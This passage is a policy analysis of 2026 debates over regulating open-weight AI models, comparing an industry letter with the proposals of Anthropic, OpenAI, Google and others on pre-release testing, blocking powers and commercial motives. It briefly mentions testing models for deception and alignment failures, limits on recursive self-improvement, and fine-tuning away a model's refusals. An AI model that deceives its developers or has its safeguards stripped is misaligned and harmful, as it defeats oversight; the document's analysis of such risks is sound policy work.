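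The argument also requires defenders to gain more from downloading open models than attackers do. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, a commentary by a technology consultancy, points out that attackers can get the same models without the refusals. Running one also takes chips and skills that Hugging Face has and most corporate security teams lack. The incident is an odd way to promote American open models, because the model that helped was Chinese and the intruding models were closed American ones.

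### Safety through outside scrutiny

The letter says openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If most of the economy relies on a few of them, a single breach or fault could cause damage in many places at once. With open weights, thousands of researchers can look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where public inspection has often made programs more secure.

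Open weights are only partly comparable to source code. A programmer can find a mistake by reading the code, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so researchers have to experiment. Open weights allow experiments that a closed provider would probably block, such as training a model to misbehave and measuring how far it goes.

The larger difference is whether users want a problem fixed once someone finds it. People running an open-source web server want to repair a security hole because it puts them at risk. But if a researcher discovers that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, anyone who wants that advice will keep the old copy. Public scrutiny therefore works well for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a tendency to leak their data, but poorly for abilities that let users hurt other people. Those abilities are the reason anyone proposes to stop a release.

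### Distillation

Willison called the passage on distillation the only surprising part of the letter. The signatories describe distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and they ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They favor targeted legal and commercial measures to address "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

The two activities look the same technically. They differ in whether the model's owner has given permission, and perhaps in whether there is deceit, such as opening thousands of accounts under false names. Nobody needs permission to distill their own model, but owners of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. The letter leaves it unclear whether breaking such a term is "unlawful" or merely a breach of contract. A startup that trains on a rival's outputs and a closed laboratory that wants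 to stop it could therefore both agree to this paragraph, and OpenAI and Google were among those who signed it.

The passage mainly protects open publishers against a badly drafted law. A ban on training with outputs from "another company's model" would apply to an American startup that trained on Muse Spark Open's outputs in compliance with Meta's licence, while a law against evading a provider's access controls would not.

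### What the letter requests and what it omits

The letter makes modest requests and doesn't name a bill, an agency or a sum of money. It asks policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Both are forms of public support, the first step on the scale. It also asks them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

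The letter's position depends largely on the word "premature", which implies that some restriction could be justified at some point. But the signatories set no test for when that would be, such as the indicators and thresholds that NTIA wanted officials to choose in advance. A company could sign the letter whether it believes restrictions will be premature for another year or forever.

The letter's most important omission is a position on whether the most capable open models must be tested before release. The signatories want the government to help fund evaluation frameworks, and they argue that openness makes rigorous evaluation possible. But outsiders can examine open weights only after release, which is too late for a test meant to inform the decision to publish.

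The signatories come close to taking a side when they favor "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" over an assumption that closed systems are safer. If a harm counts as demonstrated only after somebody has suffered it, this phrase rules out most pre-release duties. But if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, for instance by showing that a fine-tuned copy can break into a well-defended network, the phrase fits mandatory testing quite well. The rest of the text doesn't settle which reading is right.

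The letter also takes no position on liability, although liability for modified copies was Meta's main complaint about SB 1047. It doesn't ask for an exemption for open-weight models either. These omissions probably helped the letter gain signatories, since Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would have had trouble agreeing on either issue.

### Where the signatories differ

Some signatories have been more specific outside the letter. The AI Alliance, an association for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, made the sharpest objections to binding rules in 2025. It opposed New York's RAISE Act, then a bill on frontier models, partly because the bill would make developers liable for "downstream uses they cannot control". It also opposed using training computation to trigger legal duties, calling it a bad proxy for risk because smaller, more efficient models were already competing with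 the largest ones.

That criticism of thresholds is sound as far as it goes, but it could lead to rules that open developers may not like. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious remedy is a threshold based on capability, which could cover startups and universities that a computation threshold exempts. Newsom had argued along similar lines in his veto message. An association's statement doesn't bind each member, so this one is only a rough guide to what IBM and Meta want now.

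Microsoft's position has changed. In 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley was "a strong and positive step" (Smith, 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). That framework included licensing of advanced general-purpose models by an independent body, which is at the strictest end of the scale. In May 2025 Smith appeared at a Senate hearing with the heads of AMD, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI. Axios (2025) summed up their message as minimal regulation and maximum government support.

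By July 2026, two weeks before the letter, Smith was complaining that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*. He added that "without rules, businesses can't plan", a remark that The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026) also reports. Along with Google and xAI, Microsoft has agreed to give its own frontier models to American and British government institutes for testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft's statements could mean that it minds unpredictability more than testing, or that it adjusts to the mood in Washington. Either way, it seems willing to accept a clear testing rule, though it hasn't asked for one that covers open weights.

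The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, signed the letter at launch and published its own account three days later. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) summarizes the letter as urging policymakers to "encourage rather than restrict frontier open models", which is stronger than the letter's wording. The foundation also concedes more than the letter does, arguing that openness alone does not guarantee trust and that AI "still requires rigorous testing", strong safeguards and human oversight. It does not recommend that a law require the testing.

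Nvidia has come closest to accepting conditions on release, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began as the most prominent opponent of restrictions. On July 22 he called Chinese open models "excellent" and argued for embracing them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, 2026). Six days later he discussed open models with Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the intelligence committee (Washington Examiner, *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) described his message to Washington as cautionary. He has also lobbied against separate AI rules in each state, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*, but a single federal rule could be lenient or strict.

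Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched on July 27, set out a more detailed position. It opposes "blanket restrictions" and wants regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. It also wants openness to come with "strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation". Rules against misuse would apply to the person who misuses a model, so they wouldn't change the publisher's liability. The publisher or an outside tester would carry out the rigorous evaluation, but Nvidia didn't say whether it should be compulsory. Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Amazon and Hugging Face joined the alliance. Meta and AMD were not among its founding partners.

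On December 1, Huang went further in a private session with House members. He told them that Americans should be able to use open and closed models once these have been rigorously evaluated, provided that they have appropriate safety protections and meet legal and national security requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). Taken literally, this is a large concession, because it would amount to mandatory testing with a power to block release. An open-weight model would have to be evaluated before release, and one that failed would have to stay unpublished.

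Huang may have meant something looser, such as tests that developers run themselves. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), had no such condition. In it, he called open models "important to America's freedom to innovate" and said that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. Much of the statement concerned chip smuggling to China. Congress was questioning Nvidia's compliance, which gave Huang good reason to sound cooperative, so it would be risky to read either remark as a settled proposal.

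The remaining companies have said less about what they want. Intel has stated its position only through the letter and the alliance. Hugging Face raised concerns about SB 1047 in 2024, but its views no longer count as independent of Nvidia's because Nvidia bought it in September 2026. Andreessen Horowitz made detailed objections to SB 1047, then signed a letter that contains none of that detail. The table places each of them on the six-step scale by what they have asked for or opposed.

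| Company or group | Most specific position | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2026 letter | Public help with computing and shared tools, no "premature restrictions" | Step 1; against early use of steps 5 and 6; no position on step 4 |
| Nvidia | Evaluation and safeguards, no blanket restrictions | Step 1, with apparent room for step 4 and perhaps step 5 |
| Microsoft | Clear rules, and voluntary government testing of its own models | Step 1; probably able to accept step 4 |
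| Linux Foundation | Testing is necessary, and restrictions should target demonstrated harms | Step 1; no stated view on making tests compulsory |
| AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched | No liability for uses a developer can't control, no computation thresholds | Against the duties in RAISE, from step 3 upward |
| AMD and CoreWeave | Minimal regulation and maximum government support, in 2025 | Step 1 |
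| Intel and Hugging Face | The letter and Nvidia's alliance | Step 1; evaluation welcome, no stated view on step 4 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition to SB 1047, then the letter | Step 1; against duties that could stop a release |

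## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for?

The July letter takes no position on whether developers should have to submit their most capable open-weight models for testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both want such a requirement. So does Demis Hassabis, who published a plan that month as chief executive of Google DeepMind. The three disagree about who should do the testing and whether a company could still release a model that did badly. Publishers of open weights have the most at stake in the second question, because they can't recall or fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

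### Amodei's July statement

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's refusal to sign the July letter led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety to defend its business model. On July 27, in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting a ban. He acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

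Most of the statement is not about open weights. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for military dominance or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, whichever country they come from.

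He proposes three measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt.

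The chip controls would not burden American developers that publish model weights, but a law on distillation might, depending on how Congress defined "industrial-scale". Of the three proposals, only testing would apply directly to companies like Meta and Amazon.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might, because China has its own reasons to prevent biological attacks.

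### What Amodei accepts and rejects in the letter

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and give customers more control.

He rejects the claims that open-weight models necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. The word "necessarily" is his, however, and the letter says only that openness *may* be one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Its signatories could accept his objection and still keep most of their position.

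His example in Anthropic's statement is more useful than his summary of the letter. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The letter's argument about defenders concerns computer security, where a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Both sides could be right, because open models might help defenders against hackers but help attackers in biology. In that case, a sensible test would set different limits for the two.

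### From testing to a power to block

The July statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails, but *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June, does. Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable. This is the fifth step on the scale.

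Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), released at the same time, would apply the obligations to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Inkling slightly exceeds the computing threshold, so Thinking Machines would be covered if it also met one of the financial thresholds. Ai2 could train a model of any size and remain exempt as long as its AI revenue and its research and development spending stayed below those limits.

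These thresholds exempt smaller companies regardless of what their models can do, which doesn't quite match the July statement's promise to exempt less capable models. A startup with a modest budget could publish a model that was good at designing pathogens and have no duties under the framework. A large company could also have to test a mediocre model because it was expensive to train. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

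A covered developer would test its own models, publish the results, and regularly hire an independent evaluator to assess the risks. If the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place, a government agency could seek remedies. Anthropic lists fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy.

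Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting an agency that could block releases "from Day 1". The framework is more tentative, presenting the blocking powers as options and allowing policymakers to start with a lighter version.

The framework doesn't mention open-weight models, and several of its provisions fit them badly:

- An order to restrict access to a model already in use would have little effect on copies that people had downloaded.
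- The outside evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which is due every six months. If the review comes after a release, the publisher of an open-weight model can only apply the lesson to its next model.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights against theft. Anthropic's reason is that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", which, read literally, would rule out publishing any covered model's weights.

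Anthropic probably wrote these provisions with closed models in mind. In its July statement, which is better evidence of what it wants, the company said it expects some open models to pass the tests. But a legislator who copied the framework into a bill would unintentionally create problems for Meta and Amazon. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) similarly criticized the June essay, arguing that mandatory testing and weight protection together put pressure on open releases and that Amodei never addressed this.

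### Lighter tests behind the frontier

Amodei did address it in August, in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind the frontier, which would give challengers an advantage. He also supported the Trump administration's reported approach of testing frontier models before deployment and open-weight models as they came close to the frontier. He thought the right rules would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

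This is real relief for most open publishers, but a company that caught up with Anthropic would face the strict tests just as its open model became a serious alternative to Claude.

Measuring a model by its distance from the frontier also creates a safety problem. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon doesn't shrink when a competitor releases something better. If open models trail closed ones by six months and closed models gain a dangerous capability in January, an open model will have it by July. But the frontier will have advanced by then, so the open model might get a lighter test than the closed one got in January, despite having fewer safeguards. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this.

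### The essays on pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) turned from how companies release models to how fast they develop them. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

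Evaluators inside a company would suit open-weight models fairly well because they could spot problems during training, when the company could still withhold the model. Most safeguards on closed models, by contrast, depend on monitoring users after release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. The speed limit would be harder to enforce for open-weight models. The government could make Meta wait before using a new model to develop the next one, but if Meta had published the weights, anyone with enough chips could use the model for their own AI research, and regulators might not know who they were. A government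 that took the speed limit seriously would therefore have a reason to stop companies from publishing the strongest models, even if it weren't worried about hackers or terrorists.

Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He opposes a safe harbor, which would shield developers from liability if they met set conditions. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. If someone removed a model's refusals and misused it, the publisher could still face a lawsuit even if the model had passed every test, although the publisher could argue that most of the fault lay with that person.

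### OpenAI's mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI's public remarks about open models are warmer than Anthropic's but less specific. It publishes the gpt-oss models and signed the July letter. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, and that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". Axios noted that OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, but the only specific warning from OpenAI that it described was about distillation, which is thin support for the article's headline.

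OpenAI's framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is a blueprint for federal law published on June 2. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

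OpenAI also disagreed with the White House about who should do the testing. The June 2 executive order assigned it to the National Security Agency, while OpenAI wanted a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision. She concluded that a test without the power to stop a release is "not really a gate". She thought disclosure and later liability would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither can undo. She also criticized the deadline because it would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest.

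Her criticism of the deadline applies more strongly to open weights, because a publisher that had already released its model could not follow advice that arrived a month late.

OpenAI's plan would leave publishers of open weights much freer than Anthropic's. Meta, for example, could disagree with a bad evaluation and publish the model anyway. This would carry considerable legal risk, because OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, and anyone who later sued could use a published government warning as strong evidence. Many companies would probably hold the model back for that reason.

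The blueprint has no provision for open weights, and Khan points out that its incident-reporting duty assumes the developer can observe the deployment. Its rule for government purchasing has a similar gap. Federal agencies would have to avoid frontier systems that had not been evaluated "as deployed", meaning with their safeguards and not just as underlying models. That works for ChatGPT, which OpenAI deploys itself. But an agency that ran Ergo on its own servers would be creating a new deployment, and it isn't clear whether Amazon's evaluation would count.

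Open weights also fit poorly with OpenAI's international plans. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would set standards and supply AI to countries and companies that followed the rules. Axios compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to frontier models as leverage. That leverage would shrink if people could download a comparable model without joining. The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to opposing such downloads, but it gives the company a reason to care how good open models become.

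### The split over Massachusetts

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly over a Massachusetts bill. In the summer of 2026, state legislators considered several versions of a chapter on frontier AI within a larger economic development bill. One version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, relied mainly on disclosure. It would require large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and certify to the state attorney general that they were following them.

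Anthropic endorsed a stricter version that, according to Axios, required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. By September, the version Anthropic backed required testing every four months, according to a newsletter by Drecksler (2026) that summarized an article in The Information.

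OpenAI wrote to the legislators on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy an Illinois law instead. Illinois requires an outside audit once a year. Drecksler explains that the Massachusetts text required evaluators to examine the models themselves, and more often than once a year. This was a substantial difference, because an auditor can find that a company followed its own safety plan without finding out whether the plan was any good.

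OpenAI's objection was partly about whether states or the federal government should act. Lehane had argued in July that states should pass matching laws and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. After the August letters, OpenAI repeated that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. This is consistent with its blueprint, which calls for federal tests and for penalties when companies break their safety obligations. But even in the federal system it prefers, OpenAI would not let the tester stop a release. The two companies therefore disagree about enforcement as well as about which level of government should act.

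Google opposed the Massachusetts text too, arguing that no testing standards existed yet, which made both the results and compliance uncertain. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that safety groups sided with Anthropic. In early September, a legislative conference committee still had to decide whether to keep the provision in the bill.

Repeated testing would help less with open-weight models than with closed ones. Only the test before release could keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation, though results from later tests could still be used to warn hospitals, utilities and other likely targets.

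### Google's signature and Hassabis's plan

Google signed the July letter less than two weeks after Hassabis proposed a system that could eventually keep some open models off the American market. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes how his plan would work. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

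At first, labs would voluntarily share frontier models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require frontier models to pass them before anyone deployed the models in the United States. The rules would apply to models from any country.

The body would use capability benchmarks to decide which models counted as "frontier", according to Fortune (2026). That avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's thresholds, because coverage would depend on what a model can do rather than on its cost or its developer's size. The leading laboratories would pay for the body, so much of its money would come from closed developers that compete with open ones. Most of its board members would be independent, and the rest would represent industry, government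 and the open-source community, which would give open developers a say in the rules.

Google's signature on the letter is consistent with Hassabis's plan. The letter opposes "premature" restrictions, and Hassabis would make tests compulsory only after a voluntary period has shown that they work. He also wants reliable standards first, which matches Google's complaint about Massachusetts. But he wrote as the head of one laboratory, so his plan is weaker evidence of what Google would support in Congress than a company position on a particular bill would be.

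Hassabis's plan seems to have had some influence. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Amodei told Baker in August that he also supported the idea.

The table compares the three plans and places them on the six-step scale.

| Plan | Models covered | Tester | Consequence of a bad result | Place on the scale |
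|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ operations, from developers above a revenue or spending limit | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Options from fines to a bar on deployment | Steps 3 to 5 |
| OpenAI | The "most capable" models, with no figure | CAISI | The developer publishes the findings and may still release | Steps 3 and 4 |
| Google, judging by Hassabis's plan | Models that score high enough on benchmarks yet to be written | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first; later, no deployment in the United States | A voluntary form of step 4, then step 5 |

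All three leave important details to whoever writes the law. OpenAI doesn't define its threshold, and Khan notes that the blueprint's effect on startups depends almost entirely on that threshold and on who pays for compliance. Anthropic proposes figures for who is covered but leaves open who does the testing and what the penalty is. It also doesn't say how much risk would make a model fail, beyond calling the risk "significant". Hassabis is clearest about the eventual consequence, but his benchmarks don't exist yet.

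### Would a mandatory test amount to a ban?

Critics of Anthropic argue that a compulsory test could ban open-weight models without mentioning them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists the proposed power to block unsafe models under "open-source restrictions". Amodei's proposal also applies to closed models, so the label is fair only if open models would fail the test when similar closed models would pass.

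The same safety limit might allow a closed model and block an equally capable open-weight one, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without safeguards. Suppose a tester scores how much a model helps with a serious cyberattack, from 0 to 100, and fails anything above 30. Without safeguards, a certain model scores 60. Its owner offers it as a closed service with refusals, filters and account checks, which lower the score to 15, so it passes. Another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The tester fine-tunes away the refusals, as any downloader could, and the model scores 60, so it fails.

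If a tester instead left the refusals intact, the open-weight model might score 20 and pass, but the test wouldn't measure the risk from altered copies. Anthropic's framework refers to models "as deployed" and takes "active safeguards" into account, and OpenAI's blueprint also considers safeguards. Neither explains whether to count a safeguard that a user can remove.

Amodei replies that nobody should assume the outcome. He wants testing to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a promising method. If such methods work, some very capable open models could pass even a test that included fine-tuning. Most open developers would never face the test, because their models or budgets would fall below the threshold.

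The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about cost, because a startup publishing a small model for summarizing contracts would be little affected by any of the three plans. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, agrees that a well-funded laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can. But it calls a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers "the right structure", provided that AI laboratories don't set the threshold alone.

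The exemption doesn't help Meta, Amazon or startups trying to reach the frontier. If the tests count what a model can do after fine-tuning, and no method of securing the weights works, the tests would limit how capable an open-weight model could be. This is much narrower than a ban on open-weight models, since those below the limit would remain legal. But closed models could keep improving, and the gap between the best closed model and the best permitted open one would grow every year. OpenAI's plan has no such limit because CAISI couldn't block a release, although fear of liability might create an informal one.

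Supporters of a blocking power can reasonably reply that a ceiling is right if the models above it would help people commit mass murder. They would still have to decide where to set it, and they can't settle that with the test results Amodei appeals to. Before the first test, somebody has to choose whether the tester may remove a model's refusals and how much danger is too much. Those choices would largely determine which open-weight models Americans could publish.

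## Do the companies' positions follow their commercial interests?

The companies' positions mostly follow their commercial interests, though less neatly than critics on either side suggest. Companies that sell chips, hosting or advertising generally want the government to leave open-weight models alone, while companies that sell access to closed models have made the strictest proposals.

| Company | Main source of AI revenue | Stance its business would suggest | Stance it took |
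|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running models | Against anything that reduces the number of people running models | Signed the July letter at launch; opposes blanket restrictions but accepts evaluation |
| Microsoft | Cloud hosting, and software with AI built in | Against limits on what it can host; relaxed about tests it can afford | Launched the letter; wants clear rules |
| Amazon | Cloud hosting | The same as Microsoft | Signed later; published Ergo |
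| Meta | Advertising and its own products | Against liability for modified copies | Opposed SB 1047; signed at launch |
| Anthropic | Paid access to closed models | For strict rules on open weights and a ban on Chinese models | Wants mandatory tests and a power to block; opposes the ban; did not sign |
| OpenAI | Paid access to closed models | The same as Anthropic | Wants mandatory tests without a veto; signed |
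| Google | Advertising, cloud hosting and paid access to closed models | Mixed | Signed; the head of its AI laboratory proposed tests that could become compulsory |
| Hugging Face | Services for people who share and run models | Against restrictions on publishing | Raised concerns about SB 1047; signed at launch |
| Open-model startups | Custom models, fine-tuning and hosted access | Against duties with high fixed costs | Reflection AI and Arcee AI signed; Thinking Machines did not |

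It is easy to write the third column after seeing the fourth, so a close match proves less than it seems to.

### Who profits when models are free

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest, and it told investors about it before the letter was written. In its report for the quarter ending April 26, 2026, Nvidia wrote that demand for open-source models "promotes use of our products worldwide" and that restrictions on supporting such models could materially affect its business. The Taipei Times (2025) identified the first such warning in a May 2025 filing, when the company was worried about limits on Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

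A free model still needs chips to run on, so cheaper models tend to increase demand for chips. Chip sales also depend on who runs the models. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but a bank or a regional cloud company that downloads an open-weight model has to buy them, as Tom's Hardware points out. Huang said in early 2026 that open models were producing one in every four tokens. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argued that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main goal is selling chips, and that this could push down Anthropic's prices.

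But Nvidia also wants the closed laboratories to survive. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some of that money will probably reach Nvidia. Huang's statement that the world needs both closed and open frontier models fits Nvidia's interest in selling to the developers of both.

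The cloud companies' interests are more mixed than Nvidia's. Microsoft and Amazon can rent out servers whichever model a customer picks, so they have a reason to want a wide choice of models. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. A rule that drove customers from open models to closed ones would cost them some hosting business and raise the value of those stakes.

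The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argues that the letter's first signatories gain if open AI spreads. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Meta and Hugging Face have built on open models. The letter says cheap models are good for startups and universities, which is true, but it doesn't mention that several signatories sell what people need to run the models.

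### How a safety rule could protect the largest laboratories

Critics accuse the closed laboratories of regulatory capture, in which rules intended to protect the public end up serving established companies. Their argument usually starts with fixed costs. Suppose a law requires tests and paperwork that cost $10 million per model, whatever the size of the developer. Anthropic, which had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, takes in $10 million in under an hour and a half. A startup with revenue of $20 million a year would have to spend half its annual revenue.

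The startup could try to raise its prices, but it can't charge for files that anyone may download for free. It might publish fewer models, or none. Customers would then have fewer alternatives, so the large laboratory could charge more and might gain more than the $10 million it also paid. Even if everyone involved were honest about safety, the laboratory would have a reason to help write the rule, and regulators would have a reason to listen, because large laboratories employ many of the people who know how to test these systems.

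In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from services that charge by usage, or 79% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from subscriptions. If competition from free models had lowered usage prices by 10% and customers had used the same amount, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $2.6 billion lower.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The same article cites a more serious allegation from Axios, whose unnamed source said that leading laboratories, or people allied with them, had been urging officials a few times a year to ban open-source models. If true, this would be stronger evidence than a guess about their motives, because it describes what they did. But the allegation comes from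 a single source who named no laboratory, and the surrounding story was about restrictions on foreign models.

Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban. Its best response to the argument about fixed costs is that its proposals exempt smaller developers. In July 2025 it proposed transparency rules for companies with annual revenue above $100 million, or with more than $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Its June 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Anthropic would have had little reason to raise it if it wanted to burden startups with paperwork.

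The exemption only partly answers the accusation. Meta and Amazon can easily afford tests, but a test strict enough to stop them from releasing the weights of their best models would still protect Anthropic from its richest open-weight competitors.

OpenAI has responded to the suspicion by saying that Washington needs a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. Axios reported in July that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models yet. Without such standards, nobody could say what compliance would cost or which firms it would drive out. The critics have described how regulatory capture could happen, but they can't yet show that any proposed rule would cause it.

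### Companies that don't fit

OpenAI and Google signed the letter although both depend on closed models, which left Anthropic "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Commercial reasons for signing are easy to find. Google rents out cloud servers, both companies publish some open-weight models, and the letter asked for so little that signing it had little downside. Signing also spared them some of the criticism that Anthropic was getting. But if they had refused, their closed models would have seemed an equally good explanation, so self-interest doesn't help much in predicting which choice they would make.

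Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is a better test because the company had a clear commercial reason to support one. A ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors from the American market. The chip controls and action against distillation that Amodei also wants could serve the same commercial interest, since they would slow those competitors with less embarrassment. But they would not affect models that American businesses had already downloaded, so a company interested only in winning back customers would have wanted the ban as well.

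Anthropic has also taken positions that hurt it. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a fight over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a judge blocked the blacklisting in March. In June, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had raised, and the government responded with the controls that took Fable and Mythos offline. But a reputation for caution can be profitable. Axios notes that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices, and it credits the stubbornness the company showed in these disputes with helping to establish its lead.

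Meta's position is the hardest to explain by commercial interest, because the company changed what it published without much changing what it asked of regulators. In 2024, when Meta was opposing SB 1047, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that it could give models away because selling access to them was not its business. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and the first Muse Spark model, released in spring 2026, was closed. Meta still signed the July 2026 letter, three months before it published Muse Spark Open.

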